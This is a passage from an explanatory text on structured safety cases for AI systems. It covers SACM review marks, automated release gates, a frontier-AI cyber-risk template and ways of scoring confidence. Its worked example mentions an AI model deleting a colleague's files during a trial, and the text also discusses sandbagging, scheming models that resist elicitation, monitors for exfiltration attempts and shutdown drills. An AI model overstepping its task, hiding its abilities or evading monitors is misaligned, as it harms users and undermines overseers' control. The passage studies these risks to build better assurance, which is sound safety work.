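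Blocking is arguably too strict. In SCSC's example of the three sub-goals, the experts decided that the parent goal still held after one was lost, but a mechanical rule would have blocked the goal anyway. An approver may also knowingly accept a defeated claim as a residual doubt, for example by letting staff use M only on files that have backups, and the rule would still block after that decision. The rule works best when it applies to sub-claims that are essential to the argument and a named person can lift the block and give reasons.

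Neither rule takes the links into account. Suppose the sandbox testers finished their report a month before the company gave M a web browser. The report is accurate and C1 may still be true, but L1 is doubtful, and a careful author would change it to needsSupport. C1 remains "asserted", so a program that counts only claims still gives 67 per cent. A program that also checks the links would count C1 as open, giving 3 of 6, or 50 per cent.

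L4 is worse because C4, though beyond dispute, protects the production code only if M's account has no write permission, and none of the six claims covers that. The author could close every claim in the file and the argument would still be incomplete, because the status of an existing claim can't show that another claim is missing. A reviewer has to notice the gap, and could then ask the author to mark L4 as needing support.

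### What the values leave out

The record for C3 would be the same whether the author typed "assumed" and nobody has looked at it since, or the head of security checked how staff handle passwords and agreed to the assumption in writing. It does not show who reviewed the claim, when they did so, what authority they had or whether anyone approved the assumption. OMG deliberately leaves evaluation and acceptance by a separate party out of the format.

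"Defeated" has the same limitation. C6's author may have found the trial log and reported it honestly, or a reviewer may have found it and insisted on the change. An approver would probably want to know which, since it affects how far to trust the author's other five claims. The field also lacks values that a reviewer needs. It has no value for "accepted with conditions", and a claim that a reviewer has sent back looks the same as one the author never finished. The field holds one value at a time, so a new value replaces the old one. Unless the company keeps earlier versions of the file, nobody can see later that C5 went from "needsSupport" to "assumed" the day before a deadline.

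SACM does keep this kind of history for evidence. An Artifact can have dated events, including a review, and links to the people, organisations and techniques involved. A file could record that a named engineer reviewed the sandbox report on 3 March. But the links that attach people and dates can only connect artifact records to each other, so an author cannot use them to attach that engineer to C1.

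An author could work around this gap by adding a metaClaim to C3 stating that the head of security accepts the assumption, and supporting it with the minutes of the meeting. SACM also permits free-form notes and extra pairs of labels and values on any record, so a company could add "reviewedBy" and "reviewDate" to every claim. A person reading the file would understand either method. But another company's software would not be programmed to unlock anything based on "reviewedBy", or to distinguish a metaClaim that records an acceptance from one that comments on confidence, which defeats much of the purpose of a shared format. For GSN, SCSC suggests drawing an additional goal structure as a formal record of a review, but the notation has no standard mark for the reviewer's decision.

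## Reviewers' judgements and re-check marks in the draft SACM 2.4

Under SACM 2.3, an author can mark a claim as assumed, but a reviewer who agrees with the assumption has no standard place to write that down. The "Assessment" section in OMG's draft of version 2.4 would let other people store their own judgements on each claim and link while keeping the author's version, and mark anything they want to look at again.

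### Status of the proposal

OMG had not adopted the section by late September 2026. OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, the public issue list of the group revising the format, still showed issue 75, "Notion of Assessment", among 59 open issues. In June the group had set aside a morning in Chicago to review its report and five ballots of issues. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2026) gives the goals as a simpler model and easier use inside other modelling tools. The goals do not mention reviewers. OMG published a beta of version 2.4 in September for information only, so version 2.3, from October 2023, still applies for compliance.

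Formal adoption might not make much difference to reviewers. Martin (2026) reported in *update conformance* that the draft's rules on compliance did not fully match its new model. OMG has since proposed wording that makes support for assessments a separate compliance point, based on an "informative" section and a "non-normative" metamodel. A supplier's program could probably comply with version 2.4 without being able to read the marks that a regulator's program had written.

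### How an assessment overlays the author's case

The draft text in OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* assumes that several experts may assess the same case and disagree. It treats the author's own version as the first assessment. An assessment is an ordinary SACM model with a text identifier, which a company could use to look up the assessor in its own database. That section of the draft has no fields for the assessor's name, authority or reasons, or for the date.

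To comment on a claim, an assessor leaves the author's record as it is and adds a new one, called a replacer, that points to the original and gives the type of change: unchanged, addition, deletion or modification. Software could then show the case as the author wrote it or with the assessor's changes. OMG also wants authors to be able to use replacers to keep a history of their drafts, including "wrong avenues of thinking" that they dropped.

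A Gap holds a short statement of what the case lacks and can list the new elements that would supply what is missing. In a 2.3 file, a reviewer has no element to attach such an observation to.

A Null is an empty replacer that removes an element but keeps a record of the deletion. When an author deletes a claim from a 2.3 file, it disappears, whereas a claim deleted through an assessment stays in the original model with a Null pointing to it. This protects the record only if the company stops people from editing the original directly once the review has begun.

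Each replacer can also have one of five consistency statuses:

| Status | Meaning in the draft |
|---|---|
| consistent | The replacer fits what the case needs. |
| recheck | It fits for now, but the assessor wants to check it again later. |
| needsRevision | It needs a change that nobody has made yet. |
| changed | Somebody has made the change. |
| obsolete | The case no longer needs this replacer. |

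The value "recheck" is the closest SACM has come to a review flag, but it does not record who should check the claim or by when. None of the five values is a full disposition. "consistent" roughly means "accepted" and "needsRevision" roughly means "sent back", but an assessor can accept a claim with conditions only by rewriting it, and the list has no value for the approver's final decision.

### The six claims under review

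The worked example for SACM 2.3 was a case for letting a company's staff use an AI model, M, with tools. Suppose that the head of security now reviews it. Her assessment might look like this, in shortened form and with the draft's names for the values:

```
Assessment: SEC-1

C1a  replaces C1   unchanged      needsRevision
C2a  replaces C2   unchanged      consistent
C3a  replaces C3   unchanged      recheck
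C4a  replaces C4   unchanged      consistent
C5a  replaces C5   unchanged      needsRevision
C6a  replaces C6   modification   changed
     text: The model can alter only files that have a backup

N1   Null, replaces L1   deletion   consistent

G1   Gap: No claim covers the permissions of the model's account
     element: C7
C7   addition   needsRevision
     text: The model's account cannot write to production code

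L4a  replaces L4   modification   changed
     C1a, C2a, C3a, C4a, C5a, C6a, C7 -> TOP
```

The testers wrote the sandbox report before M had a web browser, so the reviewer removes the link from the report to C1, the claim that commands run only inside the sandbox. C1 then has no evidence, and she sends it back. She accepts for now that staff do not give M their passwords, but wants to check again, perhaps after the next intake of staff. C5 still needs its drill. C7 covers M's own account, which C4 leaves out.

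If the company later takes the browser away, the old report becomes relevant again and the Null becomes obsolete.

C6a needs more care. M deleted a colleague's files in a trial, so the head of security replaced "The model stays within the task" with a weaker claim about backups. She marked it "changed" because she rewrote it, but nobody has tested whether M can reach files that have no backup. Software that counted "changed" as closed would accept this claim without evidence. Somebody also has to decide whether the top claim still follows, since backups don't help if a file is leaked.

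### When assessors disagree

An assessment can contain an ordered list of sub-assessments. If two sub-assessments conflict, the one later in the list overrides the earlier one. A judgement made directly in the containing assessment overrides both.

Suppose the operations manager has found three passwords in the logs of conversations with M and marks C3 "needsRevision" in his assessment, OPS-1. The release manager combines this assessment with SEC-1. C3 needs revision if she lists SEC-1 before OPS-1, but is only due for a later check if she reverses the order. If a roll-up rule blocks the top claim for "needsRevision" but not for "recheck", the order could determine whether M goes ahead.

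This order makes sense when one person reviews successive drafts, because their latest opinion is normally the one that counts. It is arbitrary when the reviewers are different people, because a reviewer's place in the list doesn't depend on how much they know about passwords. A company could instead let the stricter judgement stand until a named person settles the conflict in the combined assessment.

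The overridden judgement at least stays in the file. If the Nimrod team had worked this way, "Tolerable" would have overridden "Open" for the fuel fire hazard, but the older mark would still have been there. An approver who looked for it could then have asked what had changed between the two.

### Claims that count as undefeated by default

The draft also removes "defeated" from the list of values that an author declares. The complaint on OMG's issue list is that "defeated" and "asCited" are separate ideas from the other values and do not belong with them. OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4* leaves axiomatic, assumed and asserted as the three declaration values. A separate tag, "needsDevelopment", can go on any element, and a separate mark for defeat can go on any part of an argument. C3 could then be both assumed and defeated, which version 2.3 does not allow.

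The new mark is a yes-or-no field called isDefeated. It defaults to "false", so a claim counts as not defeated unless somebody marks it. The field can also be empty, which according to OMG means nobody has determined the answer yet. A second field records whether the answer came from the assessor's opinion (the default), the logic of the inferences, or a stated rule.

With these defaults, a claim that an author has just typed would have the same values, "not defeated" and "by opinion", as a claim that an assessor had studied for a week and found sound. Someone could empty the first field by hand to show that a claim is still unexamined, but the claims that most need this are the ones nobody has thought about.

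It would be safer for both fields to start empty and be filled only by a recorded judgement, because an approver needs to know whether anyone has looked at a claim. The default does suit authors drafting a case, who may only need to know whether anyone has objected. Most claims in a working draft have no known objection, and setting a field on each of several hundred would be tedious. The default also has a precedent in version 2.3, which starts every claim as "asserted".

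The default matters more because of how the draft passes defeat up the argument. Version 2.3 has no rule for this. Under the draft's rule, a supported claim is undefeated if its supporting claim is undefeated, but the rule gives no result when the supporting claim is defeated. In the author's original model, counter-evidence defeats C6, one of the claims that support the top claim. The top claim would still be "not defeated", because that is its default.

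This is logically defensible, because a claim that loses its support may still be true. Leaving the top claim's field empty would then be accurate, since nobody knows any longer whether the claim holds. A company that wants the claim to block approval could store its own roll-up rule in the file and cite that rule as the reason the claim is defeated.

### From a changed part to a marked claim

OMG took the change types and consistency statuses from a figure in *Checkable Safety Arguments*, a 2024 work by Carmen Cârlan. Her framework is meant to keep a safety argument consistent with the designs and other development documents it depends on. When engineers change one of these documents, the claims that depend on it are marked.

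In the example of model M, the process could go like this:

1. An engineer installs a new version of the sandbox, and its record in the file gets a new version number.
2. A program looks for evidence that refers to the old version and finds E1, the report on attempts to break out.
3. It follows the link from E1 to C1, the claim that commands run only inside the sandbox, and marks C1 for review.
4. It follows the next link upwards and marks the top claim as well.
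5. The head of security compares the two versions. If the change affects only the colour of a warning message, she marks C1 "consistent". If it affects how the sandbox isolates programs, she marks it "needsRevision", and the testers repeat their work.

The SACM draft provides the marks but no procedure for setting them. It also lacks a good mark for step 3. The mark "recheck" means that the assessor considers the element consistent now, and "needsRevision" means that it needs a change. An automatic search establishes neither. If a company also used "recheck" for claims flagged by the search, it could not tell them apart from claims a person had looked at.

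These marks can also become too common to be useful. Every piece of evidence eventually leads to the top claim, so each small change would mark it again. If M changed weekly, its top claim would always be under review, and people would soon learn to ignore the mark. It might help to stop the search at the first claim a person can confirm and go higher only if that claim fails.

The opposite problem occurs when nobody records a dependency. When the company gave M a web browser, the sandbox did not change, so the program would not flag the report unless someone had recorded that its results held only for M's old set of tools. Problems with C3 are even harder to detect, because staff may start sharing passwords without anyone changing a file.

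*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and others, extends the idea to advanced AI models and adds indicators that a developer monitors, so that a bad reading can also trigger a review. For M, the company could stage a few attempts each week to copy out secrets. If the monitor began to catch fewer than 95 per cent of them, C2 would go back for review even if nobody had changed the monitor. Tracking indicators suits AI models better than checking documents alone, because users can find a new way to misuse a model long after its developers stop changing it.

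### An automated gate in place of a review board

In all these schemes, software sets the mark and a person then deals with it. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Zhao wants software to make most of the decisions too. The Composable Assurance Framework (CAF) replaces the manual review board with an automated gate in the release pipeline, the chain of programs that builds, tests and publishes each new version. Zhao argues that a team releasing a new model every week, or every day, cannot wait for a certification process that takes years.

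The basic record in CAF is a claim about one file, such as a dataset or a model. Its six fields are the property, a description in words, the method of measurement, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which the value holds. In one of Zhao's examples, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under a particular kind of attack. The evidence field includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches, so readers can detect when an old test result has been attached to a new model.

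When a file changes, the software marks it as "dirty", finds everything that depends on it, and reruns the checks for those parts only, reusing stored results for the rest. At the gate, a policy compares the results with fixed limits and returns "Go" or "NoGo".

Zhao follows a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its library has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the team adds 2,000 from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. A rule computes the accuracy of the combined library as an average weighted by the number of documents:

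(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The sum is correct, and nobody has to check the whole library again, but whether it is the appropriate measure depends on what users ask. If the new documents covered a popular subject and supplied half of the answers, the accuracy of what users read would be nearer to 0.875. The library would then fail a gate set at 0.90, though it would pass on the original figure.

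A rule that sounds cautious can be wrong in the same way. For two models that vote on an answer, Zhao suggests taking the lower of their scores as a "conservative" estimate, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if the pair is right only when both models are right, and the models never fail on the same input, the pair is right only 40 per cent of the time.

Other rules make one claim depend on another. The gate accepts a claim about how well the chatbot finds documents only if training finished properly, which Zhao defines as a logged validation loss below 0.05 for the last ten rounds. The claim that the chatbot is truthful depends on the accuracy of the library and how well the chatbot searches it. Zhao stores the definition of "truthful" separately from the policies that use it, so a team can update it once without changing the policies. But an engineer who drops one requirement from the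 definition loosens every gate that relies on it, so changes to definitions probably need closer human review than most releases do.

The checks continue after release. In the example, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2 to 5 per cent in a sample of 1,000 answers. Under the policy, the software alerts the engineers when the rate reaches 3 per cent and restores the previous version when it exceeds 4. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be between just under 4 per cent and over 6, so the software may have restored the previous version slightly too early, though for most chatbots this mistake would do little harm.

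The larger difficulty is that going back to the previous version may achieve nothing, given the cause that Zhao describes. The error rate probably rose because users had begun to ask about subjects that the library did not cover well, and the previous version is unlikely to cover them any better. An engineer who read twenty of the wrong answers would probably notice this, but the rule would still trigger the rollback.

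The evidence for CAF is this one example, which Zhao presents as a proof of concept. It shows how the parts would fit together, but Zhao does not compare the gate's decisions with those of a competent review board. Zhao also accepts that the method works best where evidence is "quantifiable and certain", and proposes an addition for questions such as whether a model shares human values. An expert would examine the model and sign a written review, and the gate would stay closed without it. One such policy requires a harmlessness score above 0.98 and an approved ethical review. This addition restores part of the review board's role and requires a signature, which the SACM draft does not. Where evidence conflicts, the software could take the worst result, weigh the sources by how much the team trusts them, or pass the question to a person.

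### Decisions by rule and by opinion

Some of the checks in M's case suit a rule very well, and others need a person even when the numbers are good:

| Claim | What a rule can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| C1, sandbox | The test report is newer than M's latest set of tools. | Did the testers try the attacks that matter? |
| C2, monitor | The share of attempts caught is above the limit. | Do the staged attempts resemble real ones? |
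| C3, passwords | A search of the logs finds no passwords. | Could staff share them in ways the search would miss? |
| C4, permissions | M's account has no write permission. | Is there another route to the production code? |
| C5, stopping M | A drill in the past 90 days took less than ten minutes. | Would the engineer dare to stop M during a busy week? |
| C6, staying on task | Nobody has recorded unanswered counter-evidence. | How serious were the deleted files? |

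Even the most numerical of these involves a choice. The monitor caught 388 of 400 staged attempts, or 97 per cent, and the claim requires at least 95. The claim passes if the rule is simply to compare the two numbers. It would narrowly fail under a stricter rule that required the whole of a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval to lie above the limit, because the interval starts at about 94.8 per cent. Both rules are reasonable, so somebody has to choose between them, preferably before seeing the results.

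A rule gives the same result whether or not a launch is imminent, and it checks every claim, whereas a tired board may skip some. But a rule that checks only the label cannot detect when people have relabelled a problem without solving it, as the Nimrod team did.

It is also safer to let a rule block a release than to let it allow one. People lose some time when a release is wrongly blocked, but they will usually complain until someone looks into it, whereas a wrongly allowed release may draw no complaint until something goes wrong. A company could therefore let a rule block M automatically but require a person to agree before M goes ahead.

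Under the SACM draft, an assessor who gives a rule as the reason for a decision about defeat must cite at least one, so that a later reader can find it and dispute it. A decision based on opinion needs no stated reason, and the only record of whose opinion it was is the assessment's identifier, which need not be unique. A company that adopted the draft as it stands would need its own rule requiring reviewers to add their names and reasons.

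## A template for frontier AI cyber risk, with doubts and confidence recorded

SACM provides fields for a claim's status but doesn't specify which claims a case about an AI model should contain. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out claims for one danger, that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

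The template is an inability argument, a case that a model could not do serious harm even with all its safeguards switched off. In a control argument, the model has the ability but safeguards stop it, and in a trustworthiness argument it has the ability but consistently refrains from using it. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest of the three and because developers in 2024 already relied on it, often without saying so explicitly. The argument no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability in September 2026, so nobody could seriously argue that Astra lacks the ability. The template can still be used for weaker models, and most of its problems with test evidence would also affect other kinds of safety case.

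### From the top claim to a test score

The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A full case would have similar claims about biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers, and would need an argument that risks acceptable individually are also acceptable together. The template gives no number for "unacceptable". Goemans and colleagues thought that a numerical limit supported by a set of test scores would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet deliver.

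The argument gets from the top claim to the test results in five steps:

1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which resemble nothing seen before.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, an engineer or data analyst who knows little about security uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as a water supply.
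3. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack. Here they are "capture the flag" puzzles, where the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
4. People of known skill try the puzzles, or experts estimate how such people would do. This gives a baseline score for each level of attacker.
5. The AI model tries the puzzles, either alone, with hints from an evaluator, or as an assistant to a human. If it does not beat the baseline, the developer concludes that it would not make the engineer a more capable attacker.

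Attackers come in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state, and "uplift" means raising someone to a higher tier. The engineer is in the second tier, and the third is an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. The lowest claim in the argument is that the model "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". A model that matched the apprentice would satisfy this claim but would still raise the engineer by a tier, which the argument is meant to rule out. Even if the score is accurate, the link from the score to the claim above it is faulty, so a reviewer should flag that link.

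The tiers also measure only skill, so a criminal who uses the model to launch ten times as many attacks of the same quality stays in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues list this among the gaps that later work should fill.

Nobody can test for attacks that are still unknown, so the developer promises to watch for new ones after release, revise the case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The developer cannot keep the last promise if anyone can download the model, because it cannot recall the copies.

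### Claims that no test can settle

Most steps in the argument also depend on a claim that the developer has left out nothing important. Goemans and colleagues write these claims into the diagram, which makes it possible to flag them.

| Claim | Support in the template | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The case covers all major areas of risk. | Outside assessments and standard methods of hazard analysis | Which dangers arise only in combination? |
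| Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel. | None, because the two are "opposites" | Do the definitions leave a gap? |
| The risk models are well chosen. | Work by recognised experts, or outside validation | Could a secret method of attack change the list? |
| Only the choice of puzzles and the thresholds affect whether the proxy is valid. | None | What do real attackers do that no puzzle requires? |
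| The ways of running the test suit the risk model. | Expert opinion | Would a real attacker use the model like this? |
| Poor testing and deliberate underperformance are the only key reasons for a misleadingly low score. | None | What else could hide an ability? |

Half of these have no evidence. The claim about conventional and novel attacks is not logically true under Goemans and colleagues' own definitions, although they say it is, and an author using SACM's terms would probably mark it "axiomatic". Their glossary defines a conventional attack as one whose techniques are "well-understood and currently observed", and a novel attack as one that depends on speculative AI capabilities and unknown methods. An attack that researchers have described in print but nobody has carried out is neither. An author could close this gap by rewording one definition, but someone would have to read both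 to notice it, and people tend not to check claims that look logically true.

The choice of risk models is harder to fix. Developers are to test at least the "easiest" ones, on the assumption that an AI model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. That assumption is weaker for AI models than for people, who mostly learn the basics first, because a model can fail at something simple yet succeed at something few experts could do.

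Experiments can partly test whether the puzzles are valid proxies. Evaluators can check whether people of different skill get different scores, or whether someone who has seen the scores can predict how the model will do under untested conditions. But study volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or worries, and predicting the results of further tests is different from predicting what would happen in an attack on a real target, such as a water company. An expert therefore has to judge how well the puzzle results apply to real attacks.

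A low score may also mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, which Goemans and colleagues call underelicitation. They want testers to keep trying new prompts, tools and extra training until the gains become small. How hard testers should try depends on the attacker in the risk model, since a state will put far more work into a model than a student will. The model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), though Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely in the models of 2024.

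### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning might be wrong. Goemans and colleagues attached eight to the template, some with a suggested answer:

| Defeater | Suggested answer |
|---|---|
| Novel attacks may do harm faster than monitors can respond. | None yet |
| Developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down. | None yet |
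| Governments may keep some methods of attack secret. | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Evaluators may pick tasks that the model does badly on. | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks |
| Combined scores may miss what the model can do in practice. | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks |
| People may improve the model in ways that evaluators never hear about. | Set the threshold lower, to leave a margin |
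| Attackers may have better training data than the evaluators. | Set the threshold lower, to leave a margin |
| A scheming model may resist the extra training meant to reveal its abilities. | Watch for sudden jumps in ability between models |

The template has no rule for how an unanswered defeater affects the top claim, but Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter style of assurance case, does. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the cyber template.

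On their account, a claim counts as established when it meets three conditions:

- The reasoning is valid, with every hidden premise written out as a side-claim.
- The evidence is weighty enough for people to proceed as if the lowest claims were true.
- Somebody has refuted each defeater, removed it by changing the system or the case, or accepted what is left as a residual doubt.

The weight of evidence is how much it changes confidence in a claim. A test that raises an engineer's confidence from 90 to 92 per cent has little weight, even though the final confidence is high. One measure that Barrett and colleagues describe is the confidence after the evidence minus the confidence before it. For many of the people behind the Nimrod's safety case, the evidence would have scored close to zero, since they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

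A second piece of evidence adds most when it is unlike the first. For a claim C and evidence E₁ and E₂, the rule is:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

In an invented example, a first set of puzzles leaves evaluators 60 per cent confident that a model lacks some ability. They then run an uplift study with human volunteers, expecting a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time if the model lacks the ability and 65 per cent of the time overall. A reassuring result would raise their confidence to 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.65, or about 83 per cent. If they instead repeated nearly the same puzzles, those expectations might be 98 and 97 per cent, and a reassuring result would raise their confidence only to about 61 per cent. Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much weight the evidence must have, so experts have to choose one for each case.

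A defeater can cast doubt on a claim, its evidence, or the reasoning that connects them. Proof that an amateur has already broken into a water company with the model's help would rebut the claim. Proof that the evaluators chose puzzles the model was bad at would undermine the evidence. An argument that puzzle results reveal little about attacks on water companies would undercut the step from the evidence to the claim.

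Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks and every claim above it are "unsupported". This is much the same as the rule that any unresolved sub-claim blocks the case, except that it also covers faults in the reasoning and lets people knowingly accept some doubts. To accept a doubt, someone has to assess how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If a doubt is significant and nobody can remove it, the case has failed. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 has no method for this assessment, so a team in a hurry could call a doubt minor, as the Nimrod team called a fuel fire "Tolerable".

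Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators sign a "sentencing statement" setting out why their judgement of a claim is sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence would disprove the claim.

Authors are badly placed to find defeaters in their own work. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little damage as long as there is a prosecutor. They propose that the team criticise its own case first, then colleagues from elsewhere in the company, then outsiders, with repairs after each round. They cite a case in which outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. The court comparison is imperfect because a prosecutor can demand documents, whereas an outside reviewer usually sees what the developer chooses to show. Language models can also propose defeaters.

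### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that a top claim needs ten sub-claims, each with 98 per cent confidence. If they are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If they are not independent, it is still at least:

1 − (10 × 0.02) = 0.80

This works because the chance that at least one claim fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, and it is smaller when failures overlap. If all ten claims hold or fail together, the chance that they all hold is 98 per cent. Assurance 2.0 uses both calculations, under the names "product" and "sum of doubts". Unlike the product, the sum of doubts doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. It is therefore the safer of the two when nobody knows how the claims are connected.

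They tried both on the promise to deal with novel attacks. In their version, the developer detects a new type of attack within one day, revises the safety case within five and takes the model offline within one more, which makes seven days in all. Each of these claims depends on evidence and on a side-claim about that evidence, for instance that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembled a real emergency. A further side-claim is that no time passes between the steps. The figures are hypothetical:

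| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors detect the attack within one day. | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the case within five days. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Staff take the model offline within one day. | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No time passes between the steps. | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives about 17 per cent. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives a lower limit of zero. The seven figures allow anything from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on how the claims are connected. The connections are probably strong in practice, because one team with one budget may well carry out all three activities.

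The exercise is more useful for deciding what to work on. Barrett and colleagues recorded two defeaters, that some attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks, and that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting the objection about detection would raise the product from 17 to 25 per cent, whereas refuting the one about managers would raise it only to 20. For choosing between defeaters, they propose a score:

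(probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort needed to settle it

Detection scores 1.38 and shutdown 0.85, so the team should look at detection first. Defeaters that attack the reasoning itself, or that would force a redesign, come before both. The formula is crude, since the probabilities here are about ten times as large as the gains. Without the gains, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and the order would not change. A team that cares about the gain would have to give it much more weight, which the method allows.

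Some doubts can't be handled this way. Before accepting a residual doubt about detecting novel attacks, someone must estimate the harm from an attack that, by definition, nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues see no good way to do that and suggest that developers put more effort into resilience, so that society can absorb an attack that gets through.

### A panel of fifty language models

Opinion is often the only source of figures for single claims. The Delphi method is an established way to collect it. Experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the others' views, and revise their own estimates over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and contacts to assemble human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping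 early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points.

To check the method, the team gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the website users', meaning that events it rated 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who answers "50 per cent" to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but those answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

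The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent, and the estimate for the defeater about a scheming model was 19 per cent. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, each estimate had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count as a strength because an outsider could reproduce the results. This consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the fifty panellists are copies of one model and have the same training and presumably the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. The final average also gives more weight to panellists whose answers change least between rounds, so a stubborn panellist can count as much as a well-informed one.

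For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from models. If, as they estimate, seven serious objections are each more likely right than wrong, the template needs a lot more work before anyone could rely on a case built from it. They expected this, since Goemans and colleagues had left most of the answers for later.

### Whether the figures are falsely precise

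Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods of assessing confidence, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that one number could summarize a body of evidence. Barrett and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that such methods could give implausible results and that their inventors mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

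Few experts could say whether their confidence in a claim about future hackers is 95, 98 or 99 per cent, but the difference greatly changes the overall figure. If the ten claims are independent, 95 per cent confidence in each gives 60 per cent overall, 98 gives 82, and 99 gives 90. An approver who reads only "82 per cent" can't see how sensitive it is to those small differences. The method of combining the claims can also change the decision. If the company's pass mark were 81, the same evidence would pass under the product method and fail under the sum of doubts.

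Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they apply numbers only to arguments people have already judged sound, and that their methods err on the side of caution. They say the results are for comparing versions of a case and mean little as absolute values. Their later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accounts for how far sub-claims depend on each other and how diverse they are. This addresses the assumption of independence, but the results are still unreliable if an expert more or less guessed the figures they are based on.

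The reply works for comparisons. An engineer can tell from rough inputs that better detection would help more than better shutdown drills. Rough numbers can also expose an inconsistency, because a team that is 98 per cent certain of each of ten independent claims cannot be 95 per cent certain that all ten are true. The objection still holds when the numbers are used as a pass mark, and Barrett and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

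The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because each necessary claim an author states lowers the total. A case with ten explicit claims therefore looks worse than one that hides nine of them. Bloomfield and Rushby let the author raise the figure by hand to compensate, which reintroduces guesswork.

A team can record confidence without probabilities by counting defeaters. If it has found eight and resolved six, it reports "6|8", a format that Diemert, Shortt and Weber describe. The count shows that work remains, but not how much confidence each answer adds. A team that made little effort, found two easy defeaters and answered both could report "2|2". The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* ties confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number, which is more sensible but requires someone to judge how severe each one is.

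Another option is to put the probability inside the claim. "The probability of cyber harm above $1 billion is no more than 1 per cent a year" is weaker than "no unacceptable risk" but easier to support, and a reviewer can dispute the 1 per cent. People would still have to decide how confident they were in the claim, because they can be unsure of a probability estimate too.

### A general set of templates

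Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for one danger, whereas *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for building many. Most of Lee and Zhu's team work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven families, then combine these into templates and "patterns", which are reusable pieces of argument for recurring problems.

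Several of the patterns cover situations that the cyber template leaves out. One is marginal risk, where a developer cannot show that a system is safe in absolute terms and argues instead that it is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues use a government system for evaluating tenders as their case study. The comparison is natural there because officials were already evaluating tenders by hand. But often nobody ever certified the old process, so a new system may be no worse than the old one and still not be good enough. A reviewer should therefore flag the baseline as well as the comparison.

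Another pattern deals with change. If a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the supplier may update the model overnight, and every test result in the case then describes the old version. Lee and colleagues want live measurements connected to the claims so that the case stays up to date.

Their plan also separates the roles more clearly than the cyber template does. Developers use a "builder" to assemble the case. Government bodies or accredited outsiders use a "validator" to check that the case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. A "registry" stores the validated versions so that auditors can trace changes. This would address one of the problems in the Nimrod case, that the reviewer signed without reading. But authenticity and completeness are easier to check than whether the tests used the right puzzles, so a case with genuine test results under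 every claim could pass even if the puzzles were the wrong ones.

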